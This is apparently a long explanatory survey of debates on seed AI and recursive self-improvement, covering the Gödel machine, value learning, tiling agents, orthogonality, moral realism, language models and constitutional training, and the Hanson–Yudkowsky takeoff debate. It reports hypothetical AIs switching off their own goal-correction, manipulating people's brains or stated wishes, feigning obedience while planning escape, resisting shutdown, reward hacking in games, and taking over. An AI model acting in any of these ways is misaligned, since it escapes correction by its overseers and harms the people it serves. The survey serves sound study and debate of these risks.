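The machine also does not value intelligence for its own sake. Schmidhuber notes that in some environments the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, as quickly as possible. In such an environment, the machine might delete most of its software, including its proof searcher. This would make it very stupid but would still be an improvement by its own standard.

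Schmidhuber also described the design's limits. Any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, so the machine must pass over some helpful rewrites. A real machine would also miss improvements whose proofs were too long for it to find.

More recent self-improving programs use tests in place of proofs. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, presents one such design, for coding agents that edit their own code, as an approximation of the original Gödel machine. Earlier agents of this kind kept the edits that scored best on programming benchmarks, but the researchers found that an agent's score poorly predicts how well it can keep improving itself. Such tests can also miss a change in goals that doesn't affect the score. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes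 returning to proofs, now that language models and better verification tools make them easier to produce. Each change a system makes to itself would need a proof that the change preserves some chosen property. People would still have to choose the property and state it correctly.

### Telling the seed to become good later

Programmers could instruct the seed to drop its present goals and pursue what is good once it is clever enough to understand what that is. The seed would have a reason to follow this instruction, because it would be part of the seed's present goals. Bensinger objects that somebody has to write the instruction in a form that works in the seed. The programmers cannot write down what goodness is, so they have to write down signs by which the system should recognise it. If one of the signs is slightly wrong, the system will adopt the wrong goals by following the instruction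 exactly.

Suppose the programmers define the right moral theory as the one that most people would accept after a long discussion. The system could satisfy this definition by finding a theory that deserves to be accepted, or by becoming very good at persuading people of any theory. Understanding what the programmers meant helps only if the system already has the goal of doing what they meant.

Philosophers and AI researchers call this approach indirect normativity because it specifies how to find the right values instead of the values themselves. In Yudkowsky's best-known version, coherent extrapolated volition (2004), an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and would act where those wishes agree. This would let it avoid copying its makers' prejudices. But the seed still needs a definition of what people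 would want under those conditions, and different ways of improving a person's knowledge or character might lead to different wishes.

Another version is value learning, in which the system learns what to pursue from evidence about people. Small differences in design matter a great deal. Suppose a seed assigns equal probability to a town wanting a park or a library. Building the right one scores 100, building the wrong one scores 0, and asking first subtracts 1 point. If the seed's fixed goal is to build what the town wants, guessing scores 50 on average and asking first scores 99, so it asks.

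Suppose instead that its goal is to build a park, and that a learning procedure will change this goal if the town turns out to want a library. Judged by its present goal, a future with a library is worth 0, leaving the procedure on is worth about 50, and switching it off is worth 100, so a realistic agent switches it off. Everitt and colleagues warn of this problem. The two seeds might behave identically until the second one learned how to edit itself.

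The first design is safer because learning changes the seed's beliefs but not its goal. But the design still has to define what counts as evidence of the town's wishes. If the seed treats whatever people say as final, it has a reason to influence what they say.

Bensinger gives several more reasons why an AI's grasp of language might not make the problem easy. An early seed may be too simple to understand an instruction to start understanding people. There may be no single problem of meaning to solve, since brains could encode different kinds of meaning in very different ways. Working out what people mean may also require working out what they value, in which case starting with language would not make the task easier. Language might even be messier than values, since it evolved more recently and is more closely tied to culture.

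The first of these has held up least well. Modern language models can follow complicated English instructions well before they are superintelligent, and AI companies use this ability in training by having models judge their own answers against written principles. A seed of this kind would start with a lot of knowledge about human values. This does not affect Bensinger's separate point that understanding an instruction does not determine how, or whether, a system will act on it. How trained models act on the instructions they understand, if they do at all, is a question for experiments.

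### Content, acquisition and structure

In 2001, Yudkowsky had divided the work differently. He used "Friendly AI" to mean an AI whose goals are good for people and remain so as it grows more capable. Building one that makes a particular decision correctly is a problem of *content*, building one that can learn to make such decisions is a problem of *acquisition*, and building one that wants to learn is a problem of *structure*.

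In the town example, content is the choice of a park or a library. Acquisition is the ability to find out which one people want, so it addresses a lack of knowledge. Structure determines whether the seed asks them or turns off its own learning, so it addresses a lack of concern.

Yudkowsky thought acquisition was probably the hardest of these problems in absolute terms. But anyone who builds a highly intelligent AI must already have solved most of it, because such a system must be good at learning in general. As it becomes more intelligent, it can also get better at learning about values, if its goals lead it to. Structure was the problem unique to Friendly AI, since a very capable AI can be built without solving it.

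This is why Yudkowsky had little patience for long lists of rules. A list supplies only content, and whoever writes it will certainly make mistakes. A system with a good structure could treat those mistakes as things to correct. The programmers might then teach it by answering questions about hypothetical cases and explaining their reasons. He thought even a teacher who answered on instinct might succeed, provided the system started with some strong ideas about what to absorb and what to ignore.

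Yudkowsky told designers to plan under much harsher assumptions. They should expect to make fundamental philosophical errors, and the system's goals should survive drastic changes in its intelligence, its view of the world and its design. The first version to reach superintelligence must not contain any unrecoverable error. He also raised a problem specific to seed AI. If the system that begins the takeoff is stupid enough, he wrote, perhaps no amount of programming or training could give it lasting structures. A very simple seed may have no concept of a person, let alone of what a person would want, so it may have nothing from which to build a good structure.

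### Why capability may come first

Bensinger gave three reasons to expect general AI before anyone knows how to give it good goals. One is *research inertia*. Far more people work on making AI capable than on making it safe, and they may never all realize at the same time that they should switch to safety work. Thirteen years later, alignment is an established field inside the large AI companies, but those companies spend most of their effort on making models more capable.

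His second reason is that intelligence is useful for nearly every goal, while being good for people is useful for very few. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) makes a related point, that resources help with almost any goal, so an AI could seek them without a human-like lust for power. Developers with ordinary commercial or scientific aims therefore have a reason to make AI more intelligent, whatever they think about safety. Bensinger added that a flawed attempt at a good AI is more likely to keep its intelligence than its goodness. Companies also need products that their customers like, which partly answers this argument. But that gives them a reason to make systems that win approval, which was the goal that went wrong in the example above.

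The third reason is that it is easy to set up tests that reward a system for being smarter, but much harder to set up tests that reward better answers to moral problems, since people disagree about the answers. An AI that is slightly better than people at improving AI can also make further progress even if its first efforts are clumsy. Bensinger thinks goodness, by contrast, is close to all-or-nothing, and that a half-good system that edits its own morality is at least as likely to become 40 percent good as 60 percent good.

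This last claim is the weakest part of the case. If a system judges changes by its present goals, a half-good system should mostly stay half-good unless it makes mistakes or part of its goal is to become better. In the latter case, its changes should on the whole improve it, as Yudkowsky hoped in 2001. Whether a seed's values must be almost exactly right therefore depends on whether its makers can give it a working goal of correcting them. That goal may be much simpler to specify than a whole morality, but nobody has shown how to specify it so that it survives a takeoff.

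### Whether goals stay stable at all

So far the argument has assumed that a system that wants to keep its goals can do so. Researchers study this assumption in the theory of *tiling agents*. A property tiles if an agent that has it will choose successors, or later versions of itself, that also have it, the way a pattern repeats across a tiled floor. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Abram Demski describes this as the question of when one intelligence can trust another.

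A system cannot predict in detail what a smarter successor will do, because if it could, it would already be as smart. In an abstract published in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge. They point out that it is missing from the usual theory of rational choice, in which an agent works out the value of each action and picks the best. Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, draws a comparison with Deep Blue's programmers. They could not have predicted its chess moves, but they had good grounds to believe it would try to win because they understood how it searched for moves.

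Early work on tiling studied agents that act only when they can prove that an action is safe. Such an agent could try to approve a successor by reasoning that the successor will act only on proofs, that whatever the successor proves is true, and that its actions will therefore be safe. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, blocks the second step because it implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system of proof, but each generation would then reason less powerfully than the one before, whereas a seed AI is meant to become more capable.

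An agent can also have reason to change how it makes decisions while keeping the same goal. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, use a puzzle in which a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay can expect to gain $45 on average (half of $100 minus half of $10). After heads, paying only loses $10, so on the usual theories of rational choice the agent should refuse. The agent therefore has reason to rewrite itself before the toss so that it will pay on heads, even though its goal of getting money stays the same.

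*Updateless* decision theory avoids this by having an agent do what it would have wanted to commit to in advance. Demski and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such agents never strictly prefer to modify themselves. In the simplest case, the agent chooses its whole plan for every situation at once. As long as its rewards depend only on its behaviour and not on its inner workings, it can achieve anything by behaving differently that it could by rewriting itself. But this plan leaves nothing for a later self to decide, so the proof has little bearing on whether an agent can trust a smarter successor.

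Their more realistic theorem lets the agent make one decision at a time without knowing what it will choose later, but it needs much stronger assumptions. Each self-modification may change only one future choice and may not set off further modifications, which rules out the open-ended rewriting that defines a seed AI. The agent must also value its best future action at least as highly as it would if it already knew what that action was. The researchers compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They call their results sketches and say that such theorems are far from giving practical advice. According to *Abram Demski*, a profile on the website of the research training programme MATS, Demski has since turned to a model closer to what happens in AI companies. One idealised reasoner represents human progress and another represents AI progress, and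 he asks when the first should trust the second.

The philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that an agent does not act irrationally by dropping a goal. While it has the goal, it has not yet failed to pursue it, and afterwards it no longer has a goal to fail at. This argument is about what rationality requires, not how agents will behave. A system that compares long-term futures by its present goals, as the realistic agents do, will still tend to keep those goals, even if dropping them would not be irrational. The argument has more force for a system that looks only one step ahead, since it has no reason to care what it will want later.

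Even a system that tries to preserve its goals could lose them by accident. If each redesign has a 1 in 1,000 chance of damaging them, the chance that they survive 1,000 redesigns is about 37 percent (0.999 to the power of 1,000). A careless system might not notice this problem, while a careful one might redesign itself rarely until it had a more reliable method, which would slow the takeoff.

These doubts weaken the prediction that a seed's particular mistakes will last forever. They also offer some hope that people could correct those mistakes, because a system that does not protect its goals has less reason to stop people from changing them. But they do not support the idea that intelligence corrects goals. An approval-seeking seed that loses its goal by accident could end up with any of countless others, very few of which would be good for people. A seed that started with good goals could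 lose them in the same way, so its makers would have to get its goals right and make them last.

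## The view that a dangerous machine would understand what people want

Richard Loosemore thinks no machine could be like Bensinger's genie, which outwits everyone and still pursues a crude version of the wish. The title of his 2014 paper, *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, comes from a popular scenario in which an AI built to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with reward. In a variant published by MIRI, the AI rewires people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars.

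### Loosemore's argument from consistency

To carry out the dopamine plan, the AI would have to read people's intentions accurately enough to foresee how they would try to stop it. Yet the same AI supposedly fails to understand that people want a say in their own happiness, that they change their minds about it, and that they are begging it to stop. Loosemore sees no reason why a machine would pass all the hard tests of understanding and fail this easy one. If it interprets "make humans happy" absurdly, it should make equally absurd mistakes elsewhere, and those mistakes would keep it from outwitting anyone.

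Loosemore objected to the scenario of a machine whose reasoning collapses in one area and is brilliant in all the others. He thought anyone who believed in such a machine had to explain how it could exist. He protested that he had never made the cruder claim Bensinger answered, that an AI too dumb to understand "be friendly" is too dumb to do harm.

Bill Hibbard made a similar objection in 2006. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI that learned to value smiling faces and filled the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that this AI was intelligent enough to control a galaxy but could not tell a tiny drawing from a person.

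Loosemore blames such stories on what he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, the assumption that an AI never doubts its conclusions. A superintelligence would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be wrong, and that it has to cut its searches short. If its programmers told it that the dopamine plan came from a design error, it should take them seriously. A machine that knew it was fallible but acted as if it were infallible would contain a contradiction, and Loosemore expects it to notice this and redesign itself.

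He also thinks the stories assume the wrong kind of machine, one that reasons by logic from explicit goal statements. He prefers "swarm relaxation", in which many simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible, so no single badly worded goal can override everything else. He noted that nobody had built a logic-based system with anything like human abilities, whereas the world's roughly seven billion people were all swarm systems.

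An online reply, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, argues that the problem is the machine's goal, not its logic. An AI can doubt all its beliefs without doubting its goal, because a goal is not a belief. If its goal is to make people's brain chemistry resemble a set of examples as closely as possible, their protests show that they hate the plan, but not that the plan will fail to match the examples.

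This also explains why an AI with an absurd goal need not reason absurdly about other things. If it misjudges its guards, its plan fails, which gives it both the evidence and a reason to correct the mistake. It has no such reason to correct a goal that differs from what the programmers meant, because by its own standard nothing has gone wrong.

Loosemore replied that in these scenarios, as people tell them, the machine sincerely believes it is making people happy, so critics cannot defend the scenarios by giving it some other goal. He also argued that programmers could make checking with people part of the goal itself, so that the machine would want to check as much as it wanted anything else. Yudkowsky had called code for such checks an extremely good idea, but warned that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains to make them satisfied. Loosemore asked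 why a machine meant to consult people before acting would operate on their brains before consulting them.

Each of them is right about a different design. A machine that must ask before it acts has no permission to operate, while one that scores outcomes by people's satisfaction has a reason to. Loosemore's argument shows that a competent machine that really aimed at what people mean by happiness would not choose the drip. His critics accepted this but said the hard part was giving the machine that aim.

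Today's neural networks are closer to Loosemore's swarm than to his logical machine. One misworded sentence is therefore less likely to cause disaster, but a network can weigh thousands of considerations and still pursue something its makers did not intend.

### The orthogonality thesis

The reply to Loosemore depends on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a possible mind could combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named it after a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. A superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or about making paperclips.

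Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The exceptions include a simple system without enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent one with an urgent goal of being stupid, which does not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which are likely. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. But the two could be linked in every mind that evolution or training is likely to produce, and Bostrom could still be right. For the same reason, the thesis cannot show that any particular seed AI will have bad goals. It only removes one reason to assume that its goals will be good.

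Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that AI could escape human control concerns general intelligence, which covers everything people can do and more, while the orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve a given goal. General intelligence includes the ability to step back from a task. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the child's enjoyment matters more than winning, and lose on purpose.

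Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. In the usual stories, it can work out that it will lose if someone turns it off and that killing everyone would improve its chances, but apparently not that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon call this limit arbitrary. If the machine can think far enough beyond the board to plan a bank robbery, they see no reason why it could not also ask whether its goal is worth pursuing.

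In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replied that a superintelligence could ask whether killing everyone was bad. It could think any thought that people can, but would not necessarily agree with them. Intelligence includes rejecting false statements, so a cleverer machine is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. For a machine that cares only about Go, "bad" means "leads to fewer wins". If killing everyone would not change its number of wins, it would correctly conclude that doing so was not bad in that sense.

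The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a paperclip-making machine could not recognise a worthier goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine that switched would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This answer is consistent, but it relies on the definition of a final goal and does not show which of the two goals a real system would have. Engineers may not be able to tell until the machine finds something worthier.

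Häggström also saw that in his argument he had used "bad" to mean bad by the machine's own standard. If some things are bad regardless of anyone's goals, a superintelligence might discover this.

### Whether moral knowledge would move a machine

Moral realists believe that objective moral truths exist. Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) examines an argument that adds two assumptions to this belief. The first is that people can know moral truths, in which case a superintelligence presumably would know them too. The second is moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something must have some motivation to do it. Together, these seem to imply that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally.

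Probably few experts hold both of these views, though many hold one. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 percent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41 percent towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27 percent would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks realists are less likely to be internalists, so the true figure may be lower.

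Internalism may also guarantee very little. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines it as a necessary link between a sincere moral judgement and "at least a minimal motivation". A machine could have a minimal motivation to spare people and a much stronger one to make paperclips. Many internalists also restrict the link to people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

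Dung argues that strong internalism would give no protection even if it were true. A professor of ethics might write excellent papers on what people ought to do and feel no inclination to do any of it. Strong internalists do not deny that such a person could exist. They say that the professor is not making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because the professor uses the word "ought" without fully meaning it. They would say the same about a superintelligence that said killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, so internalism would change how philosophers described the machine but not what it did.

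Bostrom's own defence is that his thesis requires few assumptions. The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs never motivate action without some desire. If Hume was right, discovering a moral truth could not motivate a machine that had no desire to be good. But Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. A machine might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs. It might be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty people use to grasp moral truths. Or it might be so unlike a human mind that it has nothing like beliefs and desires.

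Anyone who expects moral truth to make every superintelligence safe must therefore assume that skill at planning always brings moral insight, and that this insight always produces a motive strong enough to override the others. Bostrom has to assume only that one of these steps could fail in some possible mind. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit considered this indifference irrational, but the man could still be very good at planning to have his operations on Tuesdays.

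The philosopher Peter Railton makes a more modest claim, which is harder to dismiss. Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may have a common root, and points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If so, AI systems might usually become moral as they became intelligent. In a short summary of the paper, Dung adds an example from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that very few of the twentieth century's great scientists supported the Nazis. But scientists also share human emotions and a human upbringing, so the example cannot show whether intelligence would lead to morality without them.

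Dung answers Railton with evidence from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns whatever behaviour earns the most reward. The same methods can train a system to pursue almost any reward, including pointless ones. Some game-playing programs have learned to move in circles forever because this collected more points than playing the game properly. However, Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks no matter which reward it was trained on. If it could not, the training that makes a seed AI competent might also limit the goals it could have.

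Even if the moral realists are right, the outcome might not be what people want. *Against Coercion* (2026) gives AI and humans a "decent chance" of agreeing on values if moral truths are real, but adds that the AI would follow those truths whether or not its designers liked them. Müller and Cannon mention, but do not endorse, the possibility that human extinction is ethically the best outcome. A machine that discovered moral truth could therefore be good and still refuse to do what people asked.

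### Language models and the order of discovery

The arguments so far are about imaginary machines, but language models gave critics a real example. Bensinger had expected a seed AI to program well and know little about human values. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 could already answer everyday moral questions sensibly, long before any model could do AI research by itself. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would become so skilled with language before it could match people at science in general.

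Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that MIRI's researchers should therefore expect alignment to be easier than they once thought. His case depends on separating three things that an AI might do:

- *Understand* human values. It might do this and still lie about them or say nothing.
- *Specify* them, by giving people a usable verdict on whether any outcome they describe is good or bad.
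- *Care* about them, by acting to bring good outcomes about.

Barnett claims that MIRI expected specification to be hard, and that GPT-4 can already do it about as well as an average person. He accepts that MIRI never expected a superintelligence to lack understanding, and he does not claim that GPT-4 cares. As evidence of MIRI's earlier view, he cites a 2017 talk in which MIRI's Nate Soares discussed the Disney film *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a "pretty realistic" portrayal of AI. In 2010, Yudkowsky had also praised a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence.

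Barnett reads Bensinger's essay the same way. Bensinger's genie cares intensely about the goal its programmers wrote, but not about what they meant by it. If programmers can now get a much better statement of what they mean, they have part of what Bensinger said they lacked.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human judgements. He said the hard step was getting human values into the machine's *preferences*, and that better predictions help with that only as much as smoother ball bearings would help someone build a perpetual motion machine.

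Others debated whether programmers could simply tell a powerful AI to ask a language model what is good. One critic objected that they could just as easily tell it to phone a stranger and ask, which nobody regards as a solution. A defender answered that a stranger would be slower than the AI and would not know the context, whereas a language model's knowledge of values is in the same network that makes the plans. Another participant pointed out that a network with a better picture of the world makes every goal easier to specify, including the bad ones. The outcome depends on whether training picks out the good goal over its rivals.

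Barnett has the stronger historical argument. Soares's talk does present specification as a serious difficulty, and that difficulty has largely gone for ordinary requests. Barnett's conclusion is less secure for a superintelligence, which could search through enormous numbers of plans for one that scores well. An average person may judge familiar situations reliably but misjudge a plan that the machine selected because it would win approval.

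Zack Davis's 2023 dialogue *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* discusses whether a machine that understands what people want would also care about it. Its optimist, Simplicia, shows that GPT-4 agrees to let her shut it down. Its pessimist, Doomimir, compares the model to an alien actress whose captors force her to perform in a play. The actress can deliver an obedient character's lines perfectly while planning to escape after the show.

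Simplicia answers that the actress had goals of her own before she learned her lines, and that nobody has shown the same of a language model. She describes a small network that researchers trained on 80 percent of the problems in clock arithmetic. Countless rules would have fitted those problems and failed on the rest, but the network learned one that worked on all of them. Doomimir points instead to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants, yet people invented contraception. Training can evidently succeed or fail at passing on what it selects for, and neither example shows which will happen with a seed AI's goals.

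One commenter on the dialogue saw no evidence of an actress. The commenter argued that successive GPT models had become far more capable without seeming to acquire goals of their own, and that training them to predict text did not require them to have any. This argument fits a model trained only on prediction, but commercial models, as Dung notes, also go through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for producing results people want and could give them something more like goals.

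Another commenter objected that Simplicia's evidence was only a model agreeing to a shutdown in conversation, when nobody had tried to shut it down. A better test would run the model as an agent that makes and carries out plans, and see what it plans when it observes that a user is about to switch it off. Another suggestion was to give a model a command that supposedly deletes it, ask it to use the command, and see whether it does. Researchers have since measured gaps between models' statements and their behavior.

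### Constitutional training

Constitutional AI, a widely used method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, makes a model's later behaviour depend directly on its grasp of ethics. In the original version, a model answers a request, criticises its answer against a written principle, and rewrites it. Engineers train the model on the rewritten answers. The model then picks the answer in each of many pairs that better fits the principles, and these choices supply the reward for a further round of training.

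Constitutional training is a counterexample to Bensinger's point that somebody would have to translate an instruction to become good into code. The instruction stays in English, and the network's understanding supplies much of its meaning. The method also resembles the checking code that Loosemore wanted, except that most of the checking happens during training.

But it does not show that understanding alone produces good motives. Engineers chose the principles and built the procedure that lets the model's judgements change its weights. Without that procedure, the same model could recognise that an answer is cruel and still give it. The training also rewards answers that look right to the model acting as judge, so the trained model can learn any flaw that the judge misses.

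The choice of principles also matters. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) compares models trained with different versions of the method, measuring whether they endorse, and act on, beliefs and goals that would be dangerous in a far more capable AI. Making models inherently subordinate to human authorities to reduce that danger also made them easier to misuse, because a model that defers to people has less reason to refuse those who want to do harm.

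It remains unclear whether such training gives a model new motives or only new habits. During the argument over Barnett's essay, one participant asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 predicted human preferences without sharing them. Supporters of either view would need to say what they would expect to see if they were wrong. Good behaviour is some evidence of good motives, but weaker evidence when the system knows which behaviour its trainers want.

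People also disagree about how exact the motives have to be. Bensinger thought values slightly wrong at the start could be disastrous by the end. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts that this could be true of an AI that pursued long-term goals of its own, but proposes building AI that follows instructions safely instead. Such an AI would mainly need a dependable motive to reject any option that involved going rogue, and its other motives could be strange or flawed without causing a catastrophe. A seed AI would also have to apply that motive to its research, because building a successor that lacked it could do as much harm as going rogue.

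## The view that no single system is the seed

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that a single self-improving program, or the small team behind it, could outgrow everyone else. He expects AI to speed up growth enormously, but he thinks the gains will come from many firms, tools and systems that improve one another. He defended this view in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky.

### Why Hanson doubts a lone seed

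Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools help improve one another. The company plans to keep improving them in private until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan could work. He pointed out that tools often improve one another, but that the burst of progress usually ends quickly. By his count, no more than three such bursts in human history have changed the world economy's growth rate by much.

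Hanson also gave a real example, the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson argued that if a small group with a head start could leave the world behind, this one should have had a good chance. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools depend on thousands of small insights that build up among a large community of makers and users.

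Hanson thinks minds are like this too. He distinguishes a system's *architecture* (its most important and least modular features) from its *content*, the many small parts that developers can add or replace separately. If AIs improve mainly by accumulating content, and most developers follow common standards, one developer's improvement soon reaches the others, because they buy it, copy it or hear about it. The AI industry as a whole could grow very fast, but it is hard to see how one project could get far ahead of the rest.

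A lone project would need a long run of powerful insights into architecture. Hanson imagined twenty of them, each of which doubled the system's effectiveness and so helped it find the next. Together they would multiply its effectiveness by about a million, or six orders of magnitude (factors of ten), which he thought was far too little. He measured capability by something like economic output, so a system that could take over the world would have to match billions of people, and it would start out far less capable than one. He estimated that it would have to improve by over twenty orders of magnitude.

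Yudkowsky answered that he did not expect twenty orders of magnitude in a week. He expected an AI to reach a critical point after some years of work, then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it could invent nanotechnology, which would supply the rest. Hanson's twenty insights would cover that range. Much of their disagreement about size is therefore about whether an AI could turn a large gain in thinking into a much larger gain in physical power without help from the surrounding economy.

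Hanson himself thought past trends suggested that, at some point in the next century, the world economy would shift over several years to doubling every week to month. If it now doubles about every 16 years, a monthly doubling would be about 192 times as fast. He and Yudkowsky disagreed more about whether an explosion would happen in one place than about whether one was possible.

### Hall on trade and on the limits of one mind

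In his 2008 conference paper "Engineering Utopia", the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall argued that a young AI would gain more by trading with the economy than by doing everything itself, for the same reason that a person or a country does. Suppose an AI can make 10 units of software or 1 unit of hardware in an hour, and that 2 units of software buy 1 unit of hardware on the market. If it divides 100 hours equally between the two, it gets 500 units of software and 50 of hardware. If it makes only software and sells half, it gets 500 units of software and 250 of hardware. It also benefits from any progress the hardware makers achieve in the meantime.

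An online essay, *Human-AGI Integration and Trade*, replies that this period would end once AIs had absorbed human technology, after which they would trade only with one another. Even if the AI became a thousand times better at making both products, it would still do better to buy hardware at the old price. But it could now make 250 units in 15 minutes, so trade would save it very little unless the market could supply far more than that. Hall's argument is therefore strong for a young AI but weakens as the AI grows.

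Hall (2007) had earlier asked, in *Self-improving AI*, whether one mind could improve without limit, and used "universality" for the level of ability at which a program could. Human-level ability might fall short of it. In that case, people might be able to build an AI only as capable as themselves, and that AI might be able to build only another at the same level.

One reason for doubt is that chimpanzees learn but will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI. Another is that every learner needs some bias, a tendency to expect certain kinds of pattern. A strong bias makes learning faster but restricts what the system can learn, so any learner fast enough to be useful may also be limited.

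Hall's best counterexample was the scientific community, which seems to have no upper limit on what it can learn. A single scientist who lived forever and remembered everything might still become set in their ways. A community contains people with different biases, and sooner or later some of them will have a bias that fits the problem. Hall concluded that self-improvement could continue without limit only if human-level AIs reached the standard of research scientists and formed a community. He expected this to make any takeoff slower.

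One of his supporting predictions was wrong. He expected early human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", but programming was one of the first things AI learned. This error does not remove the need for a community. A more serious difficulty for Hanson's side is that one owner could own every member of Hall's community and run them all in one data centre.

### Yudkowsky's replies

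Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's project failed because its loop was incomplete. Better tools did not give the team better brains, so this was weak self-improvement. He again compared humans with chimpanzees to show the effect of a better brain. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's and a very similar design, yet this fairly small change let humans do enormously more. Chimpanzees did not share in the gains, and no amount of trade among them would have let them keep up. Yudkowsky then asked readers to imagine an AI that suddenly gained a thousand times as much computing power.

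Hanson said he did not see how this comparison showed that improvements would keep coming easily. The human brain has flaws, but knowing that a car's bumper is too heavy does not tell anyone how to build a car. He also argued from history that if changes to the brain matter much more than what people do with their brains, the arrival of humans should have raised growth rates far more than farming or industry did. Hanson thought the three increases were of similar size.

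The chimpanzee comparison shows that a large gap can open between minds of similar design. It is weaker evidence that such a gap would open between competing AI projects, because a project that fell behind could study and copy the leader's system, buy access to it or hire its designers. Chimpanzees had no comparable way to catch up with humans.

Another reply is that software can be copied instantly. Raising and training a human researcher takes decades, but a company with one good artificial researcher can run as many copies as its computers allow. Forethought argues that soon after AI can do all of AI research, developers will be able to run orders of magnitude more artificial researchers than there are leading human researchers today. One project could then produce on its own the thousands of small insights that Engelbart's team needed from other people.

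Copies of an AI system do not automatically form a community in Hall's sense, because they start with the same biases. Naam (2026) doubts that many agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* A company could vary its copies by giving them different data, instructions or training. The amount of variety this produces matters more to the argument than the number of copies the company can afford.

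Copying can also help competitors, because anyone who steals or buys a skill can duplicate it overnight, just as its developer can. In 2008, Yudkowsky thought it would be hard for AIs to share what they had learned because their designs were too different. Two AIs that formed the concept of an apple separately would effectively store it in different languages, so it would usually be easier for a new system to relearn everything from examples. Hanson replied that researchers who want to publish papers like novel designs, while commercial developers try hard to be compatible. He added that people who start from scratch rarely beat established groups that share their improvements.

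Language models partly match what Hanson and Yudkowsky each expected. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture, and today's models come fairly close to that. But much of the data is humanity's accumulated writing, and Hanson also said that an AI would have to inherit large parts of the human heritage. As Yudkowsky expected, developers cannot simply move a concept from one company's network to another's. They can, however, train one model on another's outputs, which passes on some of what the other model learned without requiring a shared design.

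*Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right*, an online essay, argues that people could merge separate AIs into one that is almost as good at every task as the best of its parts. An economy of AIs might then end up as one system. The essay relies partly on idealised mathematical models of intelligence, which show that such a merger is possible in principle but not that competing owners would agree to it.

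### What counts as the self

By late 2026, AI was plainly helping to build AI, and the dispute had moved to how much of the improvement loop lies inside the AI. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that even full automation of AI research would probably not cause runaway improvement. He estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His estimate comes from a growth model, but a simplified example shows the effect of such a shortfall. If every gain in AI led to a further gain one fifth as large, an initial gain of 1 would be followed by gains of 0.2, 0.04 and so on, for a total of 1.25. Progress would then stop unless something outside the loop restarted it.

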